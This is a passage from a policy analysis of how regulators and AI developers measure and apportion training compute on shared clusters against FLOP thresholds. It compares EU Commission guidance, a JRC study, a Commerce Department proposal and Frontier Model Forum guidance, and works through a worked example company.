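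That recommendation assumes the regulator wants one total for a whole phase of training. Erben and colleagues themselves say that only the model-based count is detailed enough when a rule treats techniques differently. Rules normally do so on a mixed-use cluster, because even the simplest rule must exclude customer inference. The practical approach is to use the hardware formula when a job has its accelerators to itself, and the model-based count when it doesn't.

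The model-based count is also better for forecasts, which the EU, California and New York all require in some form. A developer that has fixed the size of its model and the number of training tokens can calculate the total operations before the run starts. If customer demand leaves fewer chips for training, the run takes longer but uses about the same number of operations. A developer that has fixed the end date instead must also forecast how many chips will be available.

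### Where the numbers come from

On a shared cluster, the scheduler, the program that assigns accelerators to jobs, logs which chips each job held and for how long, which gives N and L. Reservations, the blocks of chips that a team or customer books in advance, also give N and L, but they include time when the chips sat idle. Chip counters give U. On the H100 generation, these include counters for the activity of the processors, the arithmetic units and the tensor cores. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) used them to compare applications. For the other formula, the job's configuration gives P, and the training log or the log of customer requests gives D.

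The hours and the utilisation have to cover the same period. The Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that servers used for training run only 80% of the time on average, and that even well-optimised models reach 35% to 45% of peak performance during that time. Average utilisation over all the hours the servers were available is therefore 28% to 36%. At these rates, a developer who multiplies reserved hours by the utilisation of a running job will overstate the compute by a quarter.

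Using an average across workloads causes a similar error. The example cluster's overall utilisation is 32%, which is lower than pre-training's because the average includes low-utilisation inference. Applying 32% to the pre-training hours would understate pre-training compute by a fifth.

Complete logs are impractical at the largest scale. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept aggregate figures: the average number of chips taking part, their utilisation and the total run time. For mixed-use compute, the developer would need separate aggregates for each workload. Failures can also make the two formulas diverge slightly. When a run crashes and restarts from its last saved copy, the chips repeat some work, which the hardware formula counts but a count of planned tokens doesn't.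 Unlike the token count, the hardware formula also includes the compute used when software recalculates intermediate results to save memory, which the European Commission allows providers to leave out.

Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that gives each activity's purpose, the calculation and the evidence for any estimate. If a regulator later decided to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, for example, the developer could add that item to the total without measuring anything again.

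### Several jobs on one chip

Workloads on a large cluster usually run on different chips or at different hours, and a scheduler log is enough to separate them. Separating them is harder when two jobs run on the same accelerator at the same time, such as a small customer-facing service that needs little of the chip and an experiment that uses the rest. The log then shows both jobs on one chip for the same hour, and the chip's counters show their combined activity.

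Erben and colleagues say that it is currently impossible to measure GPU utilisation for more than one process at a time, citing a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. If one job trains in 16-bit numbers while another serves customers in 8-bit, it is also unclear which peak rate to use, since the chip has a different one for each format. They recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format on the chip, which could double the count for an H100 that was mostly doing 16-bit work. They accept the overestimate because the threshold is meant to catch models that might be dangerous, and they think the problem is rare in frontier training, where fitting two jobs into one chip's memory is complicated.

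The recommendation gives a safe upper limit for the chip's compute but doesn't divide it between the jobs. Erben and colleagues mention running training and other work on separate hardware as a solution, though this may slow communication between chips. They would prefer rules that don't exclude particular techniques, so that nobody has to separate them. This would help when rollouts and updates share a chip, since both would count, but it can't help with customer inference, which every rule leaves out.

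The model-based formula avoids much of the difficulty because each job has its own token record. The training job's operations are 6·P·D and the service's are 2·P·D, where P and D are each job's own parameter and token counts, so the calculation doesn't depend on chip-wide counters. Some accelerators, including the H100, can also be partitioned into fixed slices, which should make the jobs easier to separate because each runs on its own processors.

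### How accurate the estimates are

Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The average difference is reassuringly small, but the spread is wide. At one standard deviation above the average, the two estimates for a model would differ by a factor of about 2.1.

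They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the average. The main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. The inconsistency hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, since the geometric mean is then 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times. When they differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean only 1.8 times, so a developer with one implausibly low estimate would benefit from the annex's version. A gap that large is probably due to a mistake in one of the inputs, which averaging would hide.

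Model H may be such a case. At 6 operations per parameter per token, 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 110 trillion tokens. None of the Commission's other language models was trained on more than 36 trillion. Perhaps the true utilisation was far below 50%, or the 370,000 hours included other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one. The guidelines don't give Model H's token count, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

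Comparing two compute estimates is useful only if they are independent. If a developer calculates utilisation as MFU, from tokens per second and 6·P, then N·L·H·U will exactly equal 6·P·D, because both are calculated from the same numbers. The match is not evidence that either estimate is right. A regulator that asks for both estimates should also ask how the developer calculated utilisation.

The European Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so they don't need two estimates. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider reports the geometric mean of two estimates that differ by a factor of less than about 1.7, both estimates will be within 30% of the reported figure. The average pair in the JRC comparison meets this condition, but some of the others probably don't.

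With a 30% margin, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could be on the wrong side of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and still be as accurate as the guidelines require. The guidelines' annex on measurement doesn't specify what a provider in that range should do. Notifying is the cautious choice, since a provider that exceeds the threshold without notifying has broken the law. The definitions in the American state laws contain no margin.

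### The running example

The company multiplies its ceiling of 4.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP by each workload's share of the accelerator-hours and by its utilisation.

| Workload | Share of accelerator-hours | Utilisation | Operations (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48% | 40% | 8.20 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 4% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 14% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Private synthetic data | 6% | 20% | 0.51 |
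| Experiments | 8% | 40% | 1.37 |
| Evaluations | 2% | 20% | 0.17 |
| Customer inference | 18% | 20% | 1.54 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **32%** | **13.67** |

The cluster performed a total of 1.37 × 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training used 48% of the hours but accounted for 60% of the operations, while customer inference used 18% of the hours and accounted for 11%. The company can check the pre-training figure against the other formula. If its model has 500 billion active parameters, the training log should record about 27 trillion tokens.

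Even with a 30% error, pre-training would be well over the EU's threshold. But the undisputed training (pre-training and the reinforcement-learning updates) comes to 8.89 × 10²⁵, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold, while the cluster's total is above it.

The company should check its utilisation figures before deciding how to classify the disputed workloads. If pre-training had run at 46% of peak instead of 40%, the undisputed training alone would exceed 10²⁶ operations and the company would have to report. If the true figures were all 30% below those in the table, the whole cluster, including customer inference, would have done less than 10²⁶ operations. If the measurements are right, whether the company has to report depends on which of the other workloads the rule counts as training.

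## Deciding which workloads count as training

The example company's pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates add up to 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold, but its other workloads could take the total over. The American state laws that use this threshold list only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Four other texts go into more detail: the European Commission's guidelines, the study for its Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule and the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

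None of these sources binds the company on the 10²⁶ threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) concern only the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they aren't legally binding even there, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 that enforcement can include fines. The guidelines' official page lists only the text of 18 July 2025, so the Commission doesn't appear to have revised them. The JRC study is outside advice, the Commerce rule never took effect, and the Forum represents the developers themselves. A company can still use the reasoning in these sources to interpret a state law.

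### What each source counts

The European Commission's general principle is that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. The principle is based on recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. This broad count applies only when a provider is checking a model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The compute used to generate a batch of synthetic data can therefore count towards the 10²⁵ threshold but not towards the 10²³ indicator.

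The European Commission first proposed a narrower rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) counted only work that was part of training or fed directly into it, which left out research, small test runs and similar work before the large pre-training run. The final text drops these limits and puts the exceptions in a list that the Commission can change, so a new technique that improves the model counts until the Commission excludes it.

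Erben and colleagues, who wrote the JRC study, would ask two questions about any doubtful workload:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to the model, because they depend on the model's current state?

The compute counts as training unless both answers are no. This rule is meant to separate work that builds one particular model from work whose product, such as a standard dataset, could train any model.

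The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register defined training to include any process of learning from data and applied its threshold to each run separately. A workload excluded from one run's total could therefore still require a report if it was a large enough run by itself.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't count operations as training if their results don't go into the final model. Its brief covers discarded versions, combined models and a few technical points, but has no guidance on rollouts, synthetic data, distillation or reward models.

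In the table, "implied" marks a reading of the general rule where the source doesn't mention the workload.

| Workload | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Commerce proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied yes |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Implied yes | Yes | Implied yes | No guidance |
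| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if reusable | Implied no | No guidance |
| Public synthetic data | No | No | Implied no | No guidance |
| Distillation: training the teacher | No | No | Only as a separate run | No guidance |
| Distillation: running the teacher | Implied yes, if the output is private | Yes, for soft labels | Unclear | No guidance |
| Reward model: training it | No | No, unless the two models train each other | Only as a separate run | No guidance |
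| Reward model: running it | Implied yes | Yes, inside the training loop | Unclear | No guidance |
| Merged models | Yes, all of them | Yes, with a shared base counted once; only the largest for some mixtures | Only as separate runs | Yes, if the developer trains them further as one |
| Failed runs | Implied no | No | Only as separate runs | No |
| Experiments | No | No | Only as separate runs | Implied no |
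| Evaluations | No | Implied no | Implied no | No guidance |

The sources agree on pre-training, fine-tuning and updates, which all adjust the model's own parameters. On nearly every other row, they disagree or leave a gap.

### Rollouts and the AlphaGo Zero case

Erben and colleagues apply their two questions to AlphaGo Zero. As the program played against itself, its neural network suggested moves at each position. Monte Carlo tree search then explored how the game might continue and chose a better move than the network's first guess. That move became a training example, and an update made the network more likely to choose such moves. The improved network then played more games.

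AlphaGo Zero used about 540 times as much compute for self-play as for the model updates based on it, so counting only the updates would make it look like a tiny training project.

Erben and colleagues count all the self-play compute as training, because the self-play fed directly into the parameter updates and the positions it produced depended on the state of the network at that moment. They add that the positions would be much less useful for training an entirely different model. This claim is the weakest part of their case, since earlier Go programs learned from the games of human experts, which shows that a record of good play can teach a player that didn't produce it. The argument for counting self-play holds without the claim, because the parameter updates had no data to use until the search had run.

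Language-model rollouts have the same structure, with a smaller imbalance. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so if a developer trains once on every token the model generates, rollouts use a third as much compute as updates. Rollouts use more compute than updates when the developer generates more than three tokens for each one it trains on, which happens easily if it discards most attempts.

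The European Commission's rule on synthetic data and its general principle both point towards counting rollouts, though it doesn't mention them by name, because rollouts are unpublished data that a model generates for training and they contribute to its capabilities. The proposed Commerce rule listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of training, and reinforcement learning requires rollouts. The case for leaving them out is that they involve the same arithmetic as customer inference, but none of the four sources makes that argument.

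### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate private synthetic data as training compute, including those for data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the 10. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public data.

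Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, public or private, from the training compute count. They compare it with human-written text, which nobody counts as compute. Synthetic data doesn't update a model's parameters by itself, and its owner can reuse it for another model. The researchers also doubt that anyone could audit a rule that counted it, since an inspector would have to find the synthetic passages in a dataset and guess which model wrote them. They acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to adopt their approach.

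The disagreement is about what the total is supposed to indicate. If it is a rough guide to how capable the model is, the Commission has the better argument, because a developer who generates 100 samples to get 10 good ones is using the compute for all 100 to make the model more capable. Whether the data can be reused doesn't change that. But the Commission's guidelines don't specify whether, when several models learn from one dataset, each model's total includes all the compute used to generate the data. A company that uses a large dataset to train five models might report the same operations five times.

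Measurement is also harder than the 100-and-10 example suggests. Developers often generate data months before deciding what goes into the final mixture, and some batches never go in. A developer that buys data may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The Commission's draft allowed reasonable, documented estimates for bought data, but the final text has only the general 30% margin and the duty to document assumptions.

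Erben and colleagues face a different problem in their second case, the open model Tülu 405B. Late in its training, AllenAI collected a set of prompts and had both Tülu and outside models answer them. Another capable model graded the answers, and AllenAI paired good ones with bad ones. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer, and the training used these probabilities as a reference. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to calculate the probabilities, since the probabilities are useless for training any other model. They leave out the compute used to generate the answers, even those Tülu wrote, because they treat the answers as reusable data.

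The compute used to generate a model's own answers counts when the model writes them during self-play, but not when it writes them beforehand. Much reinforcement learning could fall between these cases. A developer might generate a million rollouts overnight, train on the good ones in the morning and repeat this for a month. Each batch depends on the model's current state, as in self-play, but it is also a dataset that could train another model, like answers written beforehand. The Commission's rule avoids this question because it counts the compute for both kinds of data unless the data are public.

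### Distillation, reward models and merged models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. Erben and colleagues agree, because nobody can reliably work out how much of the teacher's training compute went into improving the student's data. The same reason applies to any outside model that helps with training. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would give even a small student a total at least as large as its teacher's.

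The exclusion is convenient, but a student model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own total includes. This is one reason the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher model when it supplies soft labels, which are the probabilities it gives to many possible answers instead of one chosen answer. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, because if the teacher is frozen and the text is fixed, the soft labels don't depend on the student. A developer could store them and use them to train ten students. Under the Commission's rules, a teacher that writes private training data is generating synthetic data, so that compute should count.

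A reward model scores rollouts so that training can favour the good ones. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model. It doesn't mention the compute used to run it, but its general principle would include that compute. Erben and colleagues explicitly exclude the compute used to train frozen helper models and count the compute used to run them, with an exception when two models train each other. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one model produces fake images while another learns to spot them, and each improves because the other does. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both.

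The totals differ most for merged models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission adds up the training compute of all ten, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest constituent, 10²⁵, because they expect the combination to use the models' existing abilities rather than create new ones. If the developer instead averages the weights of several models, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute but count a shared base model only once.

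They admit that their rule for mixtures would let a developer hide compute behind one slightly larger model, and suggest changing it if that happens. The Frontier Model Forum counts a combined system as one model, with all the compute, if the developer trains it further to integrate the parts. A chatbot and a safety filter that work side by side remain two models. This is the easiest of these tests to apply, because the training log records whether joint training took place.

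### Failed runs, experiments and evaluations

The European Commission leaves out compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. A large abandoned run fits this description if the developer gains only experience from it. If the developer starts the next run from the abandoned model's parameters, the abandoned run's compute counts toward the new model. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude discarded branches. Erben and colleagues compare them to published research, which every new model benefits from but no one counts toward its training compute.

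These exclusions remove a lot of compute. Denain and Wu separate final training runs from experiments, unreleased models and other uses, and the final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. A total that included every experiment might be several times larger, and it would measure the size of a company's research programme more than the ability of any one model.

Under the proposed Commerce rule, by contrast, a company would have had to report a training run that passed 10²⁶ operations even if it then abandoned the run. This suits a government that wants to know what companies can build and are trying to build, whereas the EU's rule concerns models that reach the market.

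The Commission's phrase about humans may become outdated, as Anthropic has disclosed that Claude increasingly runs experiments. If an AI system tests a thousand training settings and passes the best one directly to the next run, the improvement doesn't come through lessons that humans learned. The draft guidelines excluded this kind of search by name, but the final text doesn't. A provider could still argue that the search is exploratory research, and the Commission would have to decide.

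Evaluations are excluded by the Commission only when they are "purely diagnostic".

If a developer uses test results as rewards, or to choose the next batch of training data, the testing is part of training. Erben and colleagues count this kind of data selection, which they call active learning, as training. Every source that answers the question excludes tests used only to measure, for staff, how good or how safe the model is.

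### When training and deployment merge

All of these lists depend on someone being able to tell training a model from using it. Erben and colleagues argue that this distinction is becoming harder to draw. Self-play and synthetic data make training look like inference because the chips are generating outputs. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before they answer, so a developer can get better results by adding compute when the model runs instead of during training.

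The share of compute used after pre-training has grown quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. Erben and colleagues write that they would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described the leading developers as focused on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning's share grows, more of the total counted as training depends on how a company labels its rollouts.

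Even customer inference could count as training. If a company trains its model on conversations with customers, the answers become unpublished, model-generated training data. Read literally, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such data. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since the company would have used the compute to serve customers anyway, but the guidelines don't address the case.

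Erben and colleagues reply that regulators should by default count everything that contributes, unless they have excluded it. A list of techniques that count goes out of date whenever someone invents a new technique, and a developer could plan a model around an unlisted method, only for the regulator to add it halfway through. Inclusion by default covers new methods from the start, and later changes mostly add exclusions. They also advise against exempting safety training, which is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

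The study's test is narrower than the principle the study recommended. The test excludes any workload that gets two "no" answers, however much that workload improved the model, so it leaves out private synthetic data. The Commission's final text follows the principle more closely than the study's test does.

Counting by default still has two weaknesses. First, it treats all operations alike, although Epoch AI points out that training techniques differ in how much capability they yield for the same compute. The late stage of Tülu's training raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 with far too little compute to affect any threshold. Second, it leaves out compute spent after release, because Recital 111 covers only work before deployment. Two models with identical totals may therefore perform very differently if one reasons for an hour and the other for a second. Default inclusion works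 well for new ways of training, but a regulator worried about reasoning during use needs another measure.

### The running example

The company can now add its disputed workloads to the 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP that nobody disputes.

| Reading | What it counts | Total (FLOP) | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Pre-training and updates | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Erben and colleagues | The same, plus rollouts | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
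| European Commission | The same, plus rollouts and private synthetic data | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Commerce proposal, if reinforcement learning is a separate run | Pre-training alone, the larger run | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

Counting the rollouts as training puts the total over the threshold, with or without the synthetic data. If the rollouts are excluded, the total is only 9.4 × 10²⁵ even with the synthetic data, which is below the threshold.

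However, the total with rollouts included exceeds 10²⁶ by less than 1%, and it would fall just short if the chips generating them had run at 18% of peak instead of 20%. The total also depends on whether discarded rollouts count. The rollouts took 1.75 times as many operations as the updates, and generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so the company must have generated about five tokens for each one it trained on, assuming it used each of those once. If it counted only the rollouts it kept, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission's rule on discarded samples, which it wrote for synthetic data, would not allow that.

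The state laws don't adopt the Commission's rule, so the company could try the narrow reading in California. It would have to argue that "reinforcement learning" in the statute means only the updates, even though rollouts account for nearly two thirds of the operations in its reinforcement learning. Counting the rollouts and reporting would be safer.

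## Dividing shared compute: bright-line rules and proportional apportionment

The example company could add up its training workloads one by one because it had an operation count and a label for each. Cloud providers and developers with incomplete records may have neither. A regulator may also want a rule that doesn't depend on the developer's labels.

A bright-line rule uses a simple test to classify all of a cluster's work as either training or non-training. Proportional apportionment counts only the share of the work attributed to training. The allocation key is the quantity used to calculate that share, such as hours or operations.

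The division matters because work classed as inference usually carries no duties. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how AI rules treat inference, found that every regime it covered bases its duties on training compute and none imposes duties on inference.

### Six rules

Let W be the total operations a cluster performed in some period, and s the share that were training. Assuming the labels are correct, the cluster's true training compute is s·W. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below use the European Commission's broad reading, which counts rollouts and private synthetic data toward training compute.

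The six definitions and the error limits in the table are original to this comparison, although regulators have used parts of them. For example, the Commerce Department's capacity trigger covered a whole cluster regardless of its use.

| Rule | What it counts | Information required | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | W | Total operations | Overstates by almost W |
| Predominant use | W if s is above 50%, otherwise nothing | Total operations, and whether training exceeds half | W/2 in either direction |
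| Reserved machines | Operations on machines reserved for training | A list of reserved machines and their operations | Misses all training on shared machines |
| Accelerator-hours | Training's share of chip hours, times W | Total operations and a labelled job log | 17% of W if training chips do twice as many operations an hour |
| Operations | s·W | An operation count and a label for every workload | None, if the counts and labels are right |
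| Energy | Training's share of electricity, times W | Total operations and power readings for each job | Depends on the energy each operation uses |

### How large the errors can be

The whole-cluster rule overstates training compute by (1 − s)·W. The error is small on a cluster used almost entirely for training and very large on one that mainly serves customers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that the ratio of training to inference compute was about 1:4. On a cluster with that mix, the rule would count about five times the actual training compute.

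A predominant-use rule halves the worst-case error but adds a jump at a 50% training share. Just above 50%, the rule counts all W operations as training when only about W/2 were. At 50% or just below, it counts none, even though about W/2 were still training. Suppose two clusters each perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, one with 49% training and the other with 51%. The first did 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations of training and the second 9.2 × 10²⁵, but the rule counts zero for the first and 1.8 × 10²⁶ for the second. Under a 10²⁶ threshold, only the second company has to report, although neither did that much training. A company whose cluster performed 4 × 10²⁶ operations, 49% of them for training, would not have to report even though it did nearly twice the threshold amount of training.

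The rule's result also depends on the period it covers. Suppose a cluster uses 60% of its operations for training at night and 30% in the daytime, and performs the same number of operations in each half. Applying the rule to each half-day would count all of the night's operations as training, which is half the day's total. Applying it to the whole day would count none, because only 45% of the operations were for training. Smaller units reduce the error, because only units that contain both kinds of work can be misclassified. If each unit is a single job with one purpose, predominant use gives the same result as apportionment by operations.

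Counting only reserved machines is accurate if the company does all its training on those machines and uses them for nothing else. This method misses any training on shared machines, so a company that reserves no machines has a count of zero. The rule can also overstate training if reserved machines run other jobs when they are not training.

The error from using accelerator-hours depends on how hard the chips work. Let h be training's share of the hours, and suppose that a training chip performs k times as many operations an hour as a chip doing other work. Training's share of the operations is then

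s = h·k / (h·k + 1 − h)

Suppose a cluster performs W operations in total, spends a fraction h of its hours on training, and performs k times as many operations per hour in training as in other work. If k = 1, training's share of the hours equals its share of the operations. If k = 2 and training takes 41.4% of the hours, it performs 58.6% of the operations, so apportioning by hours understates training compute by 17.2% of W. This is the largest understatement possible for k = 2. For any k > 1, the maximum as a fraction of W is (√k − 1)/(√k + 1), which occurs when h = 1/(1 + √k). For k = 4, the maximum is a third of W.

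If all the work uses the same number format, the hours key gives the true training figure multiplied by the ratio of the cluster's average utilisation to training's utilisation. This ratio falls as customer work grows, so a company that trains as much as before but adds thousands of lightly used inference chips would report less training. With k = 2, its reported figure could fall to almost half the true figure.

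### Choosing an allocation key

Operations are the natural basis for dividing shared compute when the threshold is set in operations. But they are also the hardest to measure for each workload, so a developer or regulator might accept hours or energy instead.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the European Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. It estimates utilisation at 85% for continued pre-training, 66% for a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. If the 85% stage and the 35% stage took equal chip hours, the first would perform 71% of the operations. Both stages are training, so the figures don't measure the gap between training and customer service, but they suggest that chip hours are a poor basis for apportioning compute even within training.

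The *Thomson* figures also show how uncertain a count of operations can be. The developers measured utilisation while training the small model and used it to estimate the large model's compute. The uncertainty was about 17 percentage points for the first reinforcement-learning stage and 19 for the second, so utilisation in the second stage might have been anywhere between 37% and 76%. The 85% figure is well above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give for language-model training. Perhaps it measures how often the chips were active.

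During each reinforcement-learning stage, the developers also set aside 32 chips to run a model that scored the outputs. They counted these chips as a separate block for the whole stage. Counting reserved machines works well here because the chips were used for only one task and anyone could check how many there were.

Dividing compute by hours also requires a rule for idle chips. Suppose a log shows 60 hours of training, 30 of customer service and 10 in which chips stood ready for a rise in demand. Training's share is 60% if the company counts the idle hours as service and 67% if it leaves them out. The energy key raises the same question because idle chips draw power, but the operations key avoids it because they perform no operations.

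Number formats can shift the result the other way. An H100's peak rate roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A chip serving customers at 20% of the higher peak therefore performs about as many operations an hour as a chip training at 40% of the lower one, and the two keys give about the same split. This holds only if the regulator counts every operation equally, as the European Commission (2025) does.

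An energy key usually gives a result between those of the hours and operations keys, because a lightly used chip still draws a good deal of power but a busy one generally draws more. It would match the hours key if power didn't rise with utilisation at all, and the operations key if power rose in exact proportion. But low-precision arithmetic uses less energy per operation, so the energy key would give an 8-bit customer service operation less weight than a 16-bit training operation. The company would also have to decide whether to include cooling and the rest of the building. Energy is probably more useful as a check than as a key, and Erben and colleagues suggest using it that way, by estimating from electricity use how many hours the hardware ran.

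The 30% margin that the European Commission allows would often cover the difference between apportioning by hours and by operations. With k = 2, the hours key stays within the margin as long as training takes at least 54% of the hours. But the margin applies to a provider's best judgement, so a provider that knows its key understates training would struggle to defend using it.

### What apportionment leaves open

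Apportionment removes the jump at 50%, but the legal threshold T is still a bright line. If a cluster has performed W operations in total and a share s of them were for training, it reaches the threshold at W = T/s instead of W = T. A cluster that uses half its operations for training therefore reaches a 10²⁶ threshold when it has performed 2 × 10²⁶ in total.

On the example cluster, W is 1.37 × 10²⁶, so under proportional apportionment the company must report if training exceeds 73% of operations. Training's share is 78% on the Commission's reading, so the company would need to know it to within about four percentage points to be sure whether it must report. Under predominant use, the share would have to be wrong by more than 27 points to change the result. The two rules are equally sensitive to small errors near their own thresholds, but for this company predominant use requires much less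 precise records.

How jobs are labelled also affects the training share more than the choice of key does here. The training share of operations is 65% if only pre-training and updates count, 74% on the test that Erben and colleagues propose, and 78% on the Commission's reading. This 13-point range is more than twice the gap between the hours and operations keys. Apportionment by operations depends on many yes-or-no decisions about individual jobs, so a precise percentage can rest on a doubtful label.

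A cluster-level share also doesn't show how much compute each model used. The laws with run triggers apply to each model, but s·W covers all the training on the cluster. If the example cluster had trained two models, one with 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations and the other with 4.2 × 10²⁵, the total would exceed 10²⁶ although neither model did. A model trained on two clusters could also pass the threshold when neither cluster's share did. The company therefore has to divide the training compute by model, then add any work done for that model elsewhere.

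Some compute contributes to several models, as when a company pre-trains a base model and makes several versions from it. Casper and colleagues observe that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or model families instead of individual models. Treating a family as one unit would let a company count the shared base once. Their paper does not cover the practical rules for doing this, and someone would still have to decide when a heavily modified model becomes a new family.

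### Computation that serves both uses

Some operations serve both training and customers, as when a company trains its next model on the answers it gave to customers. More precise measurement can't divide these operations between the two purposes, so a rule has to count all of them, none of them or an agreed share.

One argument for counting none of the compute used to answer a customer is that the company would have answered anyway, so the later training added only its own computation. Another is that Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and a company answers customers mainly to serve them. The words "prior to deployment" don't settle the matter, since the answers come from a model already on the market but help to train one that isn't.

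The argument for counting all the compute used to produce the answers is that the new model couldn't have learned from them if the old model hadn't produced them. The European Commission's rule on discarded synthetic samples rests on similar reasoning. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work only if it reduces risks to society without making the model more capable. By the same logic, compute spent on customer answers would count if those answers also make a model more capable, although Casper and colleagues don't discuss that case.

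The agreed part could be the compute used to generate the answers that the company trains on. In the example, customer inference took 1.54 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company kept 5% of the answers, it would add 7.7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of its training compute. This method is a reasonable measure of what went into the model, but it contradicts the Commission's rule on discarded samples. A fixed fraction, such as half of all customer inference from which the company collects training data, would be easier to check but arbitrary.

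The way shared compute is divided can decide whether a company reports. Suppose the example company counted only pre-training and updates, 8.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and later trained on its customers' conversations. Counting all of its customer inference would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶, while counting half would bring it to 9.7 × 10²⁵. The total passes the 10²⁶ threshold only if nearly three quarters of the customer inference counts.

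Counting none of the shared compute as training is attractive for ordinary customer service, but it would also exclude compute for a service that a company gives away mainly to collect training data. A regulator could limit the exclusion to work the company would have done anyway. Applying that limit would require judging the company's motive, which job logs don't record.

### Hybrid rules

Several existing and proposed rules combine a simple default with an exception.

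The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk is a bright-line rule, but a provider can rebut it. The burden of doing so is on the provider, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and other factors that affect its capabilities. If it rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, so contesting the presumption gives the provider no grace period.

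That rebuttal is about what a model can do, but a regulator could apply the same structure to mixed-use compute by presuming that all of a cluster's work was training and subtracting whatever the company proved was something else. The example company would start at 1.37 × 10²⁶ and would have to remove 3.7 × 10²⁵ to get below the threshold. Its customer inference, experiments and evaluations total only 3.1 × 10²⁵, and private synthetic data wouldn't make up the difference, so it would have to persuade the regulator that rollouts aren't training. If it didn't expect to succeed, it could report without assembling any records.

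A safe harbour exempts activity below a fixed percentage. The European Commission applies a similar rule to companies that modify other firms' models. A modifier normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The modifier may not know that figure, since the original developer may never have published it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines give fixed thresholds for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate it. A cloud provider would need a similar fallback under any rule based on a percentage of a customer's total compute, because it sees only the part that runs on its own machines.

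A safe harbour based only on a percentage could exempt reportable training on large clusters. Suppose a rule exempted any cluster that used 5% or less of its operations for training. A cluster that did twenty times the work of the example cluster could then use 1.37 × 10²⁶ operations for training, enough for a reportable model, and still be exempt. The safe harbour would also need a cap in FLOP.

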